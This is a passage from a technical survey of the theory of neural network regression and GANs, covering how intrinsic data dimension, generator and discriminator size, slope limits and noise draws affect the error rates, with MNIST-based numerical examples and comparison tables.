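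Schmidt-Hieber allows curved coordinates instead of projections and keeps all the weights between −1 and 1, whereas in Nakada and Imaizumi's network the weights grow as ε shrinks. But curved coordinates are functions of D variables that the network has to approximate. With only ε^(−d/β) weights available, these functions need a smoothness of at least βD/d, which is 112 for β = 2 on MNIST. Chen and colleagues point out this hidden dependence on D. They use linear projections, which a network can compute exactly.

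### Neglecting rare inputs

The networks described so far are accurate at every point of the data set, even the improbable ones. Chakraborty and Bartlett require accuracy only on average. They measure the error of a network f̂ that approximates a function f as the p-th root of the average of |f̂(X) − f(X)|^p, where X is a random data point. For p = 2 this is the usual root mean squared error.

With this measure, the network can ignore a set of inputs with probability ε^p. If its output stays within fixed bounds, its error on those inputs is at most a constant, so they contribute at most a constant times ε to the result. Only the cells that cover the remaining probability need pieces of their own. For cells of side h = ε^(1/β), the neglected probability is h^(pβ). The relevant dimension is therefore Dudley's entropic dimension with h^(pβ) in place of h as the uncovered share:

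limsup, as h → 0, of log N(h, h^(pβ)) / log(1/h).

Chakraborty and Bartlett prove that for every s above this dimension, about ε^(−s/β) log(1/ε) weights are enough. The dimension never exceeds the Minkowski dimension. It is 0 for the distribution whose 784 independent coordinates take values of the form 1/k, so the number of weights can grow more slowly than any fixed power of 1/ε, though only once ε is extremely small. They warn of constants that may grow exponentially with D, and this approximation theorem is one source of them.

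### What has to be known in advance

Neural networks adapt to the low-dimensional set in the sense that these regression methods perform well without taking the set as an input. The proofs use the set's cells or charts only to show that a good network exists. Training searches through all networks of a given size, including the good one, so the network with the smallest squared error has to do about as well.

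The size of the network, however, depends on both d and β, since it is n^(d/(2β + d)). If we chose it for 28 dimensions when the data have 14, the error due to noise for β = 2 would be of order n^(−1/8) instead of n^(−2/9). For 60,000 images, that is 0.25 instead of 0.09. In practice, one can try several sizes and keep the network that predicts best on held-out data.

Nakada and Imaizumi's sphere experiment used the same architecture for every sphere dimension, with four layers and 128 units in each except the last. These networks had roughly 50,000 weights for at most 1,000 data points. For the 4-dimensional sphere and β = 2, the formula gives about 30 weights, up to a constant. The networks adapted to d even though they were far larger than the theorem prescribes, so the theorem can't fully explain why they adapted.

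Nearest-neighbour, kernel and Gaussian process regression also adapt to low-dimensional inputs. Nearest-neighbour regression averages the observations at the training points closest to an input, and it adapts because those points lie on the same low-dimensional set. Nakada and Imaizumi argue that networks have the advantage on rougher sets, since the theorems for the older methods assume a smooth manifold or a similar regularity. In a test with up to 300 points on a union of two differently shaped balls in five dimensions, networks had smaller errors than nearest-neighbour and kernel regression. The older results also cover only functions of limited smoothness, so they can't match the rates that networks reach for large β.

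### Inputs near a manifold

If noise moves the inputs off the low-dimensional set, whether the network can still adapt depends on whether f changes with the noise. If f gives the angle of a face in an image, for example, sensor noise doesn't change it. Chen and colleagues cite work by Alexander Cloninger and Timo Klock on functions whose value at an input near the manifold equals their value at the closest point on it. In a simpler case from Schmidt-Hieber, f does not depend on some of the coordinates, so those coordinates can vary freely without increasing the size of the network. The exponent is still d/β even if the inputs have Minkowski dimension D. Choosing the size of the network requires knowing d and β, but not which coordinates are irrelevant to f.

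When a function changes away from the manifold, the ambient dimension can still have some effect. Chen and colleagues describe a result by Zuowei Shen and co-authors for inputs in a neighbourhood of a manifold, where the exponent involves a dimension between d and D. *Learning of deep neural network regression estimates using gradient descent with pruning* (2026) covers inputs within a distance δ of a manifold.

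### Whether training finds the network

These theorems about size show only that a good network exists. The regression rates also assume that training finds the network with the smallest squared error, which Schmidt-Hieber calls "extremely hard if not infeasible" to compute. The networks in his theorem and in that of Chen and colleagues are also sparse, so most of their weights must be zero, and training would have to determine which ones.

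Recent work has removed the need for sparsity. *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves a rate that depends on d instead of D for networks in which every unit feeds into every unit of the next layer, when the data lie on a smooth manifold. *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions* (2026) does the same for data on sets of low Minkowski dimension and reaches the best possible rate up to a logarithmic factor. It also covers functions built from simpler ones. Both papers still analyse the network with the smallest error, without considering how to compute it.

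Other results concern gradient descent, the method of repeatedly adjusting the weights in the direction that reduces the error. Kohler (2025), in *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network*, proved that for networks with many more weights than data points, gradient descent on all the weights reaches a nearly optimal rate for smooth functions. Kohler, Krzyżak and Molinero Römer (2026), in *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data*, proved that when the inputs lie on a manifold, the rate for such networks depends on the dimension of the manifold and not on D. Their result allows data points to depend on one another, as in a time series, as long as the dependence decays exponentially fast. *Gradient descent with pruning* also gives a faster rate for data on a manifold.

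For regression, there are now proofs that gradient descent can adapt to low-dimensional inputs. They apply to particular training procedures, and Kohler and colleagues use a smooth S-shaped activation function instead of ReLU.

*Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (Yu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach to networks with too many weights for the usual theory. It bounds the gap between a trained network's error on a sample and its error on the population, without counting weights. The main term is of order n^(−1/d_k), up to an arbitrarily small change in the exponent, where d_k is the upper Wasserstein dimension of the outputs of layer k. This term comes from applying Weed and Bach's rate for the empirical distribution to those outputs instead of to the images.

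However, the bound is for a network fixed before the sample is drawn. For such a network, the average of a bounded loss over n examples already converges at the rate n^(−1/2) in any dimension. The bound therefore doesn't explain why a network fitted to the sample also performs well on new data, and Yu and colleagues say they do not analyse the learning algorithm.

Results on gradient descent for regression don't transfer directly to GANs, because regression minimises a single objective, whereas each network's objective in a GAN changes whenever the other network does. Chakraborty and Bartlett say that accurately estimating the resulting optimisation error remains a challenge.

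## What the generator must represent

A regression network trains on pairs of inputs and outputs, which specify the function it has to approximate. A generator has no such target, because the data set contains images but not the noise vectors that should produce them, and many maps lead to the same distribution. For example, if z is uniform between 0 and 1, so are 1 − z and |2z − 1|. Theorists therefore need to find a map that turns noise into the data distribution before they can work out how large a network must be to approximate it.

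The network g only has to be close to that map on average. Suppose g* maps the noise Z exactly to the data distribution. Moving each output g(Z) to g*(Z) turns the generated distribution into the data distribution, so the W1 distance between them is at most the average distance from g(Z) to g*(Z). A network can therefore be badly wrong for a small share of the noise and still have a small W1 error.

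### Assuming a smooth true generator

Chakraborty and Bartlett assume in their main theorem that a map with smoothness α turns l-dimensional noise into the data. A network can approximate this map by Yarotsky's method of grids and Taylor polynomials, applied on a cube with l dimensions instead of D. For a W1 error of ε, the network needs about ε^(−l/α) log(1/ε) weights. Each pixel value is a separate function of the l noise coordinates, so the number of pixels affects the constant but not the exponent. For l = 14 and ε = 0.1, the formula without the logarithm gives 10^14 weights if α is 1 and 10^7 if α is 2.

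Making the generator's approximation error much smaller than the sampling error gains little. If the sampling error is of order n^(−1/s), matching it under the theorem for W1 takes about n^(l/(αs)) weights, up to constant and logarithmic factors. Without those factors, l = s = 14 and n = 60,000 give 60,000 weights for α = 1 and about 245 for α = 2.

The assumption excludes data in separate pieces, and it is already demanding when connected data are sparse in places. Suppose the data lie along a curve and z is a single number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A generator that runs along the curve once must have a slope of 1/p wherever the data have density p per unit of length. If the density falls to 0.01 on some stretch, the slope there is 100, and if it falls to 0, the generator has to jump. Dahal and colleagues make the related objection that earlier theories, including that of Schreuder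 and colleagues, in effect describe the whole data set with one chart, while a general manifold needs several.

### Gluing local maps together

Dahal and colleagues construct the map for a bounded d-dimensional manifold with positive reach τ. The noise is uniform on a cube with d + 1 coordinates, one more than the dimension of the data. The construction has four steps:

1. Cover the manifold with finitely many geodesic balls of radius πτ/2. A geodesic ball contains every point within a given distance of its centre, measured along the manifold. Balls of this size unroll smoothly onto a flat d-dimensional ball.
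2. Divide the data distribution among the balls. Where K balls overlap, each gets 1/K of the density.
3. For each ball, take the optimal transport map from the uniform distribution on the d-dimensional cube to the ball's share of the data, unrolled flat. This map has the smallest average squared distance between input and output. Rolling its output back onto the manifold gives a local generator.
4. Split the interval from 0 to 1 into one piece per ball, as long as the ball's share of the probability. The first noise coordinate selects a ball, and the other d coordinates go into its local generator.

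A circle of radius 1 has reach 1, so each ball is a half-circle. Three half-circles centred at 0, 120 and 240 degrees cover the circle. Each half-circle shares one outer third with each neighbour, so its density there is half its density in the middle third. The first noise coordinate selects one of the half-circles with equal probability. The second picks a position on that half-circle, sending a quarter of its values to each outer third and half to the middle third.

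The extra coordinate lets the map jump from one ball to another, so the local generators don't have to fit together. The balls don't have to touch, so the construction also works for separate pieces. A network can't represent a jump exactly, but it can approximate one with a steep ramp in the first coordinate. Noise that falls on a ramp may produce a point far from the manifold. Narrower ramps make such points rarer, which shrinks their contribution to W1.

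The density on the manifold has to stay between two positive constants because the proof uses a theorem by Luis Caffarelli about optimal transport between such densities. The theorem guarantees that each transport map has some smoothness α between 0 and 1, but doesn't give its value. The resulting network has about log(1/ε) layers with up to D·ε^(−d/α) units each. For MNIST and ε = 0.1, this bound is about 8 × 10^16 units per layer if α is close to 1 and 8 × 10^30 if α is 1/2. Even if the generator only has to match the sampling error, the formula gives about D·n^(1/α) units per layer, which is more than the D·n numbers in the data set because α is below 1. The construction keeps D out of the exponent, but it doesn't show how a network of ordinary size could be enough.

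### Resting at the data points

*On the capacity of deep generative networks for approximating distributions* (Yang, Li and Wang, 2021) uses a single noise coordinate and assumes nothing about the shape of the data. As the noise value increases, the generator's output stays at one data point for an interval, then moves quickly to the next. The map below is for the samples 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, with uniform noise and a probability of 0.01 for each move between samples.

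| Noise z | Output |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.333 | Rests at 0.2 |
| 0.333 to 0.343 | Moves in a straight line from 0.2 to 0.5 |
| 0.343 to 0.667 | Rests at 0.5 |
| 0.667 to 0.677 | Moves in a straight line from 0.5 to 0.9 |
| 0.677 to 1 | Rests at 0.9 |

This generator reproduces one of the samples 98 per cent of the time. Its W1 distance from the empirical distribution is 0.0035, as can be shown by moving the remaining outputs to the ends of their crossings. Making the crossings a tenth as long reduces the distance to 0.00035 but raises the slopes from 30 and 40 to 300 and 400.

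With images, a crossing fades one picture into the next. The map for n images has 2(n − 1) corners, and a network with one hidden layer can compute it using one ReLU unit per corner. For MNIST, that takes 119,998 units and about 94 million weights, twice the number of pixel values in the data set. Yang and colleagues also describe deeper, narrower networks, such as one with 52 hidden layers of 5,489 units each. They prove that no network architecture can produce all such maps with fewer than about D·n weights.

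Huang and colleagues use this construction to make the generator term in their error bound zero. Chakraborty and Bartlett use a similar one to drop their assumption that the true generator is smooth. Their network then needs about n weights, with no limit on their size. Dahal and colleagues object that a generator of this kind memorises the sample.

The construction can also approximate the true distribution. If the data have intrinsic dimension d, about ε^(−d) well-chosen points approximate the distribution to within ε in W1, so a network with about D·ε^(−d) weights is enough. Yang and colleagues describe this as the first proof that the size of a generator can depend on the intrinsic dimension. *High-Dimensional Distribution Generation Through Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports a similar efficiency for histograms, whose density is constant on each cell of a grid. Storing the generator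 takes exactly the theoretical minimum number of bits for encoding such distributions.

The following table compares the constructions, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants.

| Construction | Noise coordinates | Size for a W1 error of ε | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth true generator (Chakraborty and Bartlett) | l | ε^(−l/α) | One smooth map must produce the data |
| Glued local maps (Dahal and colleagues) | d + 1 | D·ε^(−d/α) per layer, with an unknown α below 1 | Manifold with a density between positive constants |
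| Resting at points (Yang and colleagues) | 1 | D·ε^(−d) | Extremely steep crossings |

### Separate classes and stray images

When the data lie in separate pieces, the generator's output must change steeply in places. A continuous generator has connected output, so it must either miss some of the pieces, a failure known as mode collapse, or produce images in the gaps between them.

Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, calculated how many such stray images there must be. Suppose the data lie on two equally likely pieces a distance Δ apart, the noise is normal, and the generator has slope at most L and produces both pieces equally often. Its precision p, the share of generated images that lie on the data's support, satisfies

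p + Δ/(L√(2π)) · exp(−t²/2) ≤ 1,

where t is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p/2.

The proof uses the two sets of noise vectors that produce the two pieces. Because the slope is at most L, these sets are at least Δ/L apart, and all the noise between them produces stray images. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the region between them contains the least probability when it is a flat strip of width Δ/L through the centre of the noise, where the normal density is about 0.4. For Δ = 5, at least 4 per cent of the generated images are strays when L = 50, and at least 36 per cent are when L = 5.

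When the data have more pieces, the noise space needs more borders between the regions that map to them. Tanielian and colleagues prove that, for M equally likely pieces, precision tends to 0 as M grows if L stays fixed and the generator still covers the same share of the data. They assume that the noise regions for the pieces, each widened by Δ/(2L), divide the noise space equally. With Δ/L = 1 and a thousand pieces, all covered, precision is at most 21 per cent.

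Data in one piece cause the same difficulty if they form dense clusters with few points in between. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, consider an equal mixture of two normal distributions with standard deviation σ and centres a distance a apart. Any generator that produces this mixture exactly from normal noise must have a slope somewhere of at least

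σ · exp(a²/(8σ²)).

For σ = 1, the minimum is 7 when the centres are 4 apart, 90 when they are 6 apart and about 270,000 when they are 10 apart. The bound does not depend on the latent dimension or on the ambient or intrinsic dimension of the data, so it is no weaker for low-dimensional data.

The strays add little to W1, however. In the example with Δ = 5 and L = 50, they make up 4 per cent of the output. If they are spread evenly along straight lines between the pieces, their average distance from the nearer end is 1.25, so they add only about 0.05 to W1. The sampling error for MNIST could be nearly 3 on the same pixel scale. A W1 guarantee can therefore hold while one picture in 25 is visibly wrong. Total variation counts every stray in full, however close it is to the data. Salmona and colleagues prove that when the pieces are separate, total variation stays above a positive bound for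 any finite L.

### Experiments and remedies

Tanielian and colleagues trained Wasserstein GANs on clusters in the plane and found that the generator was steepest along the borders between the regions of noise that map to different clusters. With 25 clusters far apart, precision fell close to 0. With nine clusters, discarding the 30 per cent of outputs produced where the generator was steepest made precision almost perfect.

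For images, they compared this remedy with two others. DeliGAN replaces the normal noise with a mixture of normal distributions, and DMLGAN trains several generators that specialise in different parts of the data. Precision is the share of generated images that are at least as close to some real image as that real image's k-th nearest real neighbour, with distances measured between classifier features. Recall reverses the roles of real and generated images. The MNIST results, with precision and recall in per cent, were as follows.

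| Method | Precision | Recall | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein GAN | 91.2 | 93.7 | 24.3 |
| Same, without the steepest 10% | 92.5 | 92.9 | 26.9 |
| Same, without the steepest 20% | 93.3 | 91.8 | 33.1 |
| DeliGAN | 89.0 | 93.6 | 31.7 |
| DMLGAN | 93.4 | 92.3 | 16.8 |

The steepest outputs included digits that could be either a 0 or a 6, as the theory predicts. But judging by the figures, only about 17 per cent of the discarded images were imprecise, compared with 7 per cent of those kept, so gaps between classes seem to account for only part of the imprecision. Tanielian and colleagues conclude that discarding images makes the more elaborate models unnecessary, but on MNIST, DMLGAN did slightly better on all three measures than discarding 20 per cent. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, discarding 20 per cent gave the highest precision, 89.8 against 86.3 for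 the plain GAN, but recall fell from 88.2 to 84.9.

*Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), which introduced DMLGAN, describes a version that learns how often to use each generator. Using every generator with equal frequency works poorly when the number of generators doesn't match the number of separate pieces of the data. In a test on separate line segments, an ordinary Wasserstein GAN covered all the segments with one connected set. The version with ten generators and learned frequencies found the correct number of segments without that number being specified in advance.

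Class labels are another remedy. BigGAN receives the desired class as an input, so it doesn't have to cross from one class to another, but gaps can remain within a class. For varied subjects such as bubbles, discarding the steepest outputs improved BigGAN's pictures more than its standard method, which avoids extreme noise values. The standard method worked well for simpler subjects such as parachutes.

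A steeper generator is an alternative, but Salmona and colleagues point out that developers often limit the slope to keep training stable. BigGAN is one example. Diffusion models avoid this conflict by generating an image in many small steps, none of which has to be steep. Fifty steps that each stretch distances by a factor of 1.2 can together stretch them by a factor of 9,100.

### Choosing the latent dimension

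Yang and colleagues' construction shows that one noise coordinate is enough to approximate any bounded distribution in W1. Huang and colleagues note that the same holds for noise with more coordinates, because a network can project the noise onto one coordinate.

If l is smaller than d, the generator's output covers a negligible part of a d-dimensional manifold, so the older measures of discrepancy take their largest values, infinity for the KL divergence and log 2 for the JS divergence. The JS divergence can stay at log 2 even when l = d. Yang and colleagues give the example of data spread evenly around a circle. A ReLU generator with one noise coordinate can only produce straight segments, which meet the circle in finitely many points, so the JS divergence is log 2 for a network of any size. Yet a regular polygon with 100 corners on a circle of radius 1 is never more than 0.0005 from the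 circle, and its W1 error is correspondingly small.

However, a generator with too few input coordinates must be very steep. A curve that passes within 0.1 of every point of a 14-dimensional unit cube must be about 10^13 long, because each unit of its length comes within 0.1 of only about 10^(−13) of the cube's volume. A generator that maps one uniform number in [0, 1] to this curve needs a slope of at least 10^13 somewhere.

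Extra noise coordinates need not make the generator larger. In Chakraborty and Bartlett's formula, the number of weights grows as ε^(−l/α), which is 10^128 for BigGAN's 128 noise coordinates when α = 1 and ε = 0.1. If some smooth map can produce the data from 14 of those coordinates, the network can ignore the other 114, and the exponent falls to 14/α, which gives 10^14. A latent dimension somewhat above d is therefore the safer choice. The generator can use a spare coordinate to select a piece of the data, as in Dahal and colleagues' construction, or leave it unused.

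## The discriminator, and where the ambient dimension returns

A discriminator has to handle all D pixel values, while a generator takes only l noise coordinates as input. Many guarantees, including those of Schreuder and colleagues and of Chakraborty and Bartlett, set this difficulty aside by letting the discriminator be any function with slope at most 1, or any Hölder function. A real discriminator is a network with a limited number of weights, and training can reduce only the differences between real and generated data that the network can detect with some setting of those weights.

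The neural net distance, which Sanjeev Arora and colleagues defined in 2017, is the IPM whose test functions are the discriminator networks. They found a trade-off between this distance and W1, which is summarised in *Distribution Approximation and Statistical Estimation Guarantees of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2020), a revised version of the paper that contained the first GAN rate for smooth densities. The neural net distance between the sample and the true distribution shrinks quickly as n grows, but two distributions can be far apart even when it is small. A small W1 does mean that the distributions are close, but the number of samples needed to make it small grows exponentially with the dimension.

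### What a small discriminator can miss

Suppose the discriminator has J weights and its output stays between −1 and 1. A finite list of test functions can approximate all such networks to a given accuracy, and the logarithm of the list's length is roughly proportional to J. With n samples, the largest sampling error over the list is therefore about √(J/n), up to logarithmic factors and a factor for the depth. This error falls as n^(−1/2) whatever the dimension of the data. With 10,000 weights, an error of 0.1 takes about a million samples, compared with 10^14 for W1 in 14 dimensions.

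The original bound also contained an unspecified constant, which measures how strongly the discriminator's output reacts to changes in its weights. Chen and colleagues describe two later improvements. The first makes the constant explicit, but its bound grows exponentially with the number of layers. The second gives a bound that is polynomial in the size of the discriminator and applies to networks trained with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch distances.

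The same estimate shows how much a small discriminator can fail to detect. If a generator produces only N fixed images, drawn at random from μ, the neural net distance between its output and μ is about √(J/N), which is 0.01 for J = 10,000 and N = 100 million. But if the data are 14-dimensional, the W1 distance is of order N^(−1/14), or 0.27 for the same N.

A one-dimensional example shows how this happens. On the interval from 0 to 1, a ReLU discriminator is a piecewise linear function. Let the data be uniform on the interval, and let the generator produce the midpoints of 1,000 equal cells with equal probability. Wherever the discriminator is straight across a whole cell, its average over the cell equals its value at the midpoint, so only cells that contain a corner can contribute to the difference between its averages on real and generated data. A discriminator with 10 corners and slope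 at most 1 can therefore detect at most 1 per cent of the W1 distance, and it would need a corner in every cell to detect all of it.

### The cost of a rich discriminator

If the discriminator networks come within ε of every function with slope at most 1, the neural net distance is no more than 2ε below W1, but a smaller ε requires a larger J. On the D-dimensional cube, Yarotsky's construction uses about ε^(−D/β) weights for test functions of smoothness β, so the sampling error in the neural net distance becomes √(ε^(−D/β)/n). This equals ε when ε = n^(−β/(2β + D)), which is the rate in the first theorem of Chen and colleagues. Their rate therefore balances the approximation error against the sampling error. For MNIST with β = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives an error of 0.986 and a discriminator with about 58,000 weights, which is small only because the error is so large.

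Huang and colleagues avoided the compromise in 2022. Their bound on the sampling error doesn't depend on the size of either network, so the discriminator can be as large as the approximation requires.

### Accuracy wherever the generator can put images

If the discriminator were built like Nakada and Imaizumi's regression network, with pieces only for the cells that contain data, its size would be determined by d. But the error bound requires the discriminator to be accurate on generated images as well as real ones.

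Nobody knows in advance where the trained generator will put its outputs, so the proof must cover every generator in the class. The generators that Huang and colleagues use can concentrate their outputs at any n points of the cube, so the discriminator must be accurate on the entire cube.

Suppose the data are uniform on the bottom edge of a unit square, and the discriminator can be any function of the horizontal coordinate with slope at most 1. On that edge, this class matches every function on the square with slope at most 1, so it would be ideal for regression. Now let the generator produce the same segment at height 1/2. The W1 distance is 1/2, but the discriminator's distance is zero because the horizontal coordinates have the same distribution. Using height as the test function would distinguish the two segments, but height is 0 at every data point, so a network that only has to be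 accurate on the data can leave it out.

In their theorem for low-dimensional data, Huang and colleagues therefore combine a rate that depends on d with a discriminator whose size depends on D. A ReLU network of width W and depth L can approximate functions of smoothness β on the cube with an error of order (WL)^(−2β/D), up to logarithmic factors. To match the sampling error n^(−β/d), the product of width and depth has to be about

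WL = n^(D/(2d)).

The smoothness β cancels because smoother test functions are easier to approximate, but their sampling error is also smaller, so the approximation has to be more accurate. For MNIST, D/(2d) is 784/28 = 28, and 60,000^28 is about 10^134. At fixed depth, this is the width, and the number of weights is on the order of its square, or 10^268.

The constants make this worse. The width in the proof contains a factor of 3^D, which is about 10^374 for MNIST. For β = 1, the bound on the approximation error is 6D/⌊(WL)^(2/D)⌋, where W and L are the width and depth before constants and logarithms. When WL = n^28, the bound is 4,704/2 = 2,352, even though the test functions never exceed 1 in absolute value.

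### Sufficient, but not shown to be necessary

A size of 10^134 suffices for the proof. Part of that size is unavoidable if the proof relies on uniform accuracy over the whole cube, because Yarotsky's lower bounds show that networks of moderate depth need about ε^(−D/β) weights for such accuracy, whatever the construction. But the theorem doesn't show that a GAN's discriminator needs uniform accuracy over the whole cube. The discriminator only has to reveal the differences between μ and the distributions that the generator can produce.

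Yu Bai and colleagues used this freedom in 2019. For certain classes of generators, they found small discriminator classes whose neural net distance is reliably comparable to W1. For Gaussian distributions, for example, two-layer ReLU networks are enough. A generator with invertible layers needs a discriminator with only one more layer than the generator has. Sample sizes then need not grow exponentially with the dimension, even though the guarantee is in W1.

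The restriction is severe, however, because every layer of the generator must be invertible and so must have exactly as many units as the image has pixels. Some generator of this kind must also produce the data distribution exactly. Chen and colleagues object that networks this narrow can't approximate general functions. Chae's estimator follows the same idea without requiring invertible layers, but it can't be computed in practice.

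### How many noise draws

The discussion so far assumed that training uses the exact average of the discriminator's score over all possible noise. If it uses a fixed set of m noise vectors instead, the generator can adapt to the peculiarities of that set. The additional error is twice the largest gap, over all discriminators f and generators g, between the average of f(g(Z)) over the m draws and its average over all noise. Huang and colleagues bound this gap by roughly

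√(number of weights × depth / m),

counting both networks and ignoring logarithms. Their discriminator is so large that their theorem asks for about n^((3D + 4β)/(2d)) noise draws when d is at most D/2. For MNIST and β = 1, the exponent is 84 and the number is about 10^402.

Much of this comes from a loose step in the proof, which multiplies the largest possible number of weights, n^(D/d), by the largest possible depth, n^(D/(2d)). A single network can't have both. A network of width W and depth L has about W²L weights, so the number of weights times the depth is about (WL)², which is n^(D/d) for every shape the theorem allows. With this product and a generator of fixed depth, the same formula gives n^((D + 2β)/d), or about 10^268.

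Chakraborty and Bartlett arrive at a similar number in a different way. Their discriminator can be any Hölder function of D variables, and their bound treats generated images as if they could fill the cube. The error from m generated images is of order m^(−β/D) when D is large. For this to be no larger than n^(−β/d), m must be at least n^(D/d), or n^56 for MNIST, which is again about 10^268. In their version without a smooth true generator, the exponent is larger by 1, which raises the number to about 10^272. They point out that practitioners can generate as much noise as they like, so the requirement may matter less to them, and they ask whether future work could reduce it.

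If the generator's slope is limited, an argument from the analysis of the sampling error reduces the number m of noise vectors needed. When f has slope at most 1 and g has slope at most L, the gap for all such pairs at once is at most L times the W1 distance between the m noise vectors and the noise distribution. This bound is of order L·m^(−1/l) for l above 2. To match n^(−1/d) with l = d, we need m = L^d·n. For MNIST with d = 14 and L = 10, that is 6 × 10^18, which is still huge, but D no longer appears in the exponent. The argument doesn't cover generators that rest at the data points, because their crossings are too steep.

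Training also doesn't usually reuse a fixed set of noise vectors. Arjovsky and colleagues, for instance, drew new ones for each update of the discriminator. The generator then has no fixed set to adapt to, and the fresh noise gives unbiased estimates of the exact average. The random error that remains in each update is part of the optimisation error.

### Limiting the slope

Limiting the discriminator's slope instead of its number of weights is one way to avoid the dilemma. If no discriminator has a slope above γ, the sampling error in the neural net distance is at most γ times the sampling error in W1, whatever the size of the networks. For low-dimensional data, the W1 error is of order n^(−1/d).

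The difficulty is finding networks that approximate every slope-1 function and also have a small slope. Even a close approximation can be very steep. If a network differs from its target by a zigzag that rises and falls by 0.001 within a width of 0.000001, the error is tiny but the zigzag has a slope of 2,000.

Huang and colleagues gave an explicit upper bound on the discriminator's slope, which they believed to be the first for such approximations. For β = 1 and a fixed depth, the bound is on the order of the width squared, or about 10^268 in the MNIST example. Its size does not weaken their main theorems, because the generator's error there is at most the bound times the generator's W1 distance from the sample, and a generator that places its output at the data points can make that distance as small as necessary.

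The slope matters more when the generator can't copy its target exactly. In another theorem, Huang and colleagues assume that the data have a density of smoothness α and train the GAN on a smoothed version of the sample. The generator must then be more accurate by a factor equal to the slope limit. For α = β = 1 and D = 784, they allow a generator whose width squared times depth is about n^1566. If the slope limit did not grow with n, the same calculation would give about n^2.

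The later version of the paper by Chen and colleagues (2022) limits the discriminators more tightly. A discriminator's output changes by at most 10D times the largest change in any pixel, or 10d times in a special case where the discriminator first reduces the image to d coordinates. Neither limit depends on n. Chen and colleagues use this tighter control to prove two theorems about low-dimensional data.

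**Data in a flat subspace.** The first theorem assumes that the data fill a bounded convex region of a d-dimensional linear subspace, with a smooth density that stays above a positive constant there. The generator turns d noise coordinates into d new ones and then places them in D-dimensional space with a learned linear map U. The discriminator applies a learned linear map to reduce the image to d coordinates and scores the result. Up to logarithmic factors, the expected W1 error is of order

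n^(−1/(2 + d)).

This is the only theorem in the group whose discriminator is both a network and reasonably small. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the discriminator has about D·d weights for the projection and about n^(d/(2 + d)) for the rest. For MNIST that would be 10,976 plus about 15,000 weights, with an error factor of 0.50.

The learned projection deals with the problem of the segment at height 1/2, because a discriminator that can project onto any direction will find one in which the generated images leave the data's subspace. Chen and colleagues have to show that the same small network can handle both the data's subspace and the generator's, which they call the hard part of the discriminator's approximation error. They use the trained generator's optimality to prove that its subspace nearly coincides with the data's, so the GAN finds the right subspace without a preliminary step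 such as principal component analysis.

They concede that real data rarely lie in a linear subspace, and even the pictures of the turning face form a curved sheet. The theorem also assumes that d is known, because the projection has exactly d outputs.

**Mixtures of curved pieces.** The second theorem allows curvature. The data distribution is a mixture of K components, and each component is the image of the uniform distribution on a d-dimensional cube under a map of smoothness at least 1. The pieces may be separate or overlap, and the maps need not be reversible. With noise of d + 1 coordinates, the expected W1 error is at most

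C_δ · D · n^(−1/(d + δ))

for any δ above 0, where C_δ does not depend on n. For MNIST, one could take the ten digits as the components.

Here the discriminator again has to approximate slope-1 functions on the whole cube, so its width is of order n^(D/d), or 10^268 for MNIST. Chen and colleagues call it overparameterised and explain that the rate still holds because the discriminator's slope is limited. The slope limit solves the statistical problem but does not make the network smaller. The bound also contains a factor of D, which turns the factor of 0.46 for MNIST into about 360. No two points in the 784-dimensional unit cube are more than 28 apart, so the bound is informative at n = 60,000 only if C_δ is small.

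### Slope limits in practice

In practice, developers use several methods to limit the slope, and none of them reproduces the assumption of the theorems exactly.

The original Wasserstein GAN clips the discriminator's weights, and the effect depends on the network's width. If weights are at most 0.01 in absolute value, a layer with p inputs and p outputs can stretch distances by a factor of up to 0.01p, which is 0.1 for p = 10 and 10 for p = 1,000. Over four such layers, the maximum factor is 0.0001 for p = 10 and 10,000 for p = 1,000. The same clipping range can therefore make a narrow discriminator nearly flat while allowing a wide one to be very steep.

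In 2017, Ishaan Gulrajani and colleagues introduced a gradient penalty for Wasserstein GANs, a term in the training objective that pushes the discriminator's slope towards 1 at randomly chosen points between real and generated images. This constrains the slope mainly where the generator is likely to move next. It doesn't guarantee the slope at other points, and a few thousand points cover a negligible part of a 784-dimensional cube.

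Spectral normalisation divides each layer's weight matrix by the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. No layer can then increase distances, so the slope of the whole network is guaranteed to be at most 1. However, this can weaken the discriminator. For example, the simplest ReLU network for |x| adds ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Each of its two layers can stretch a vector by √2, so after normalisation the network computes |x|/2 and reveals only half the difference that |x| would.

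Huang and colleagues note that the slope condition may be hard to satisfy in practice, and leave the effect of these methods on the convergence rate to future work. Chakraborty and Bartlett give a similar reason for not using network discriminators: it is still hard to prove that regularisation makes them well-behaved.

### Where the ambient dimension remains

The following table shows how D enters each theorem when the error is W1 or the nearly equivalent Hölder distance with β = 1. It omits logarithmic factors, and "exact average" means that the theorem does not limit the number of noise draws.

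| Theorem | Exponent of n in the error | Constant | Network sizes | Noise draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, smooth density (2020) | Yes: n^(−1/(2 + D)) | Polynomial in D | Discriminator: n^(D/(2 + D)) weights | No: n |
| Schreuder and colleagues (2020) | No: n^(−1/d) | Only through the slope of the true generator | Discriminator is not a network | Exact average |
| Huang and colleagues, low-dimensional set (2022) | No: n^(−1/d) | Grows with D in the proof | Discriminator: width times depth n^(D/(2d)) | Yes: n^((3D + 4)/(2d)) |
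| Chen and colleagues, linear subspace (2022) | No: n^(−1/(2 + d)) | Polynomial in D | Discriminator: D·d + n^(d/(2 + d)) weights | Exact average |
| Chen and colleagues, mixture (2022) | No: n^(−1/(d + δ)) | At least a factor of D | Discriminator: width n^(D/d) | Exact average |
| Chakraborty and Bartlett, smooth true generator (2024) | No: n^(−1/s) for any s above d | Possibly exponential in D | Discriminator is not a network; D is not in the generator's exponent | Yes: n^(D/d) |

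## Copying the training data, and doing better than copying

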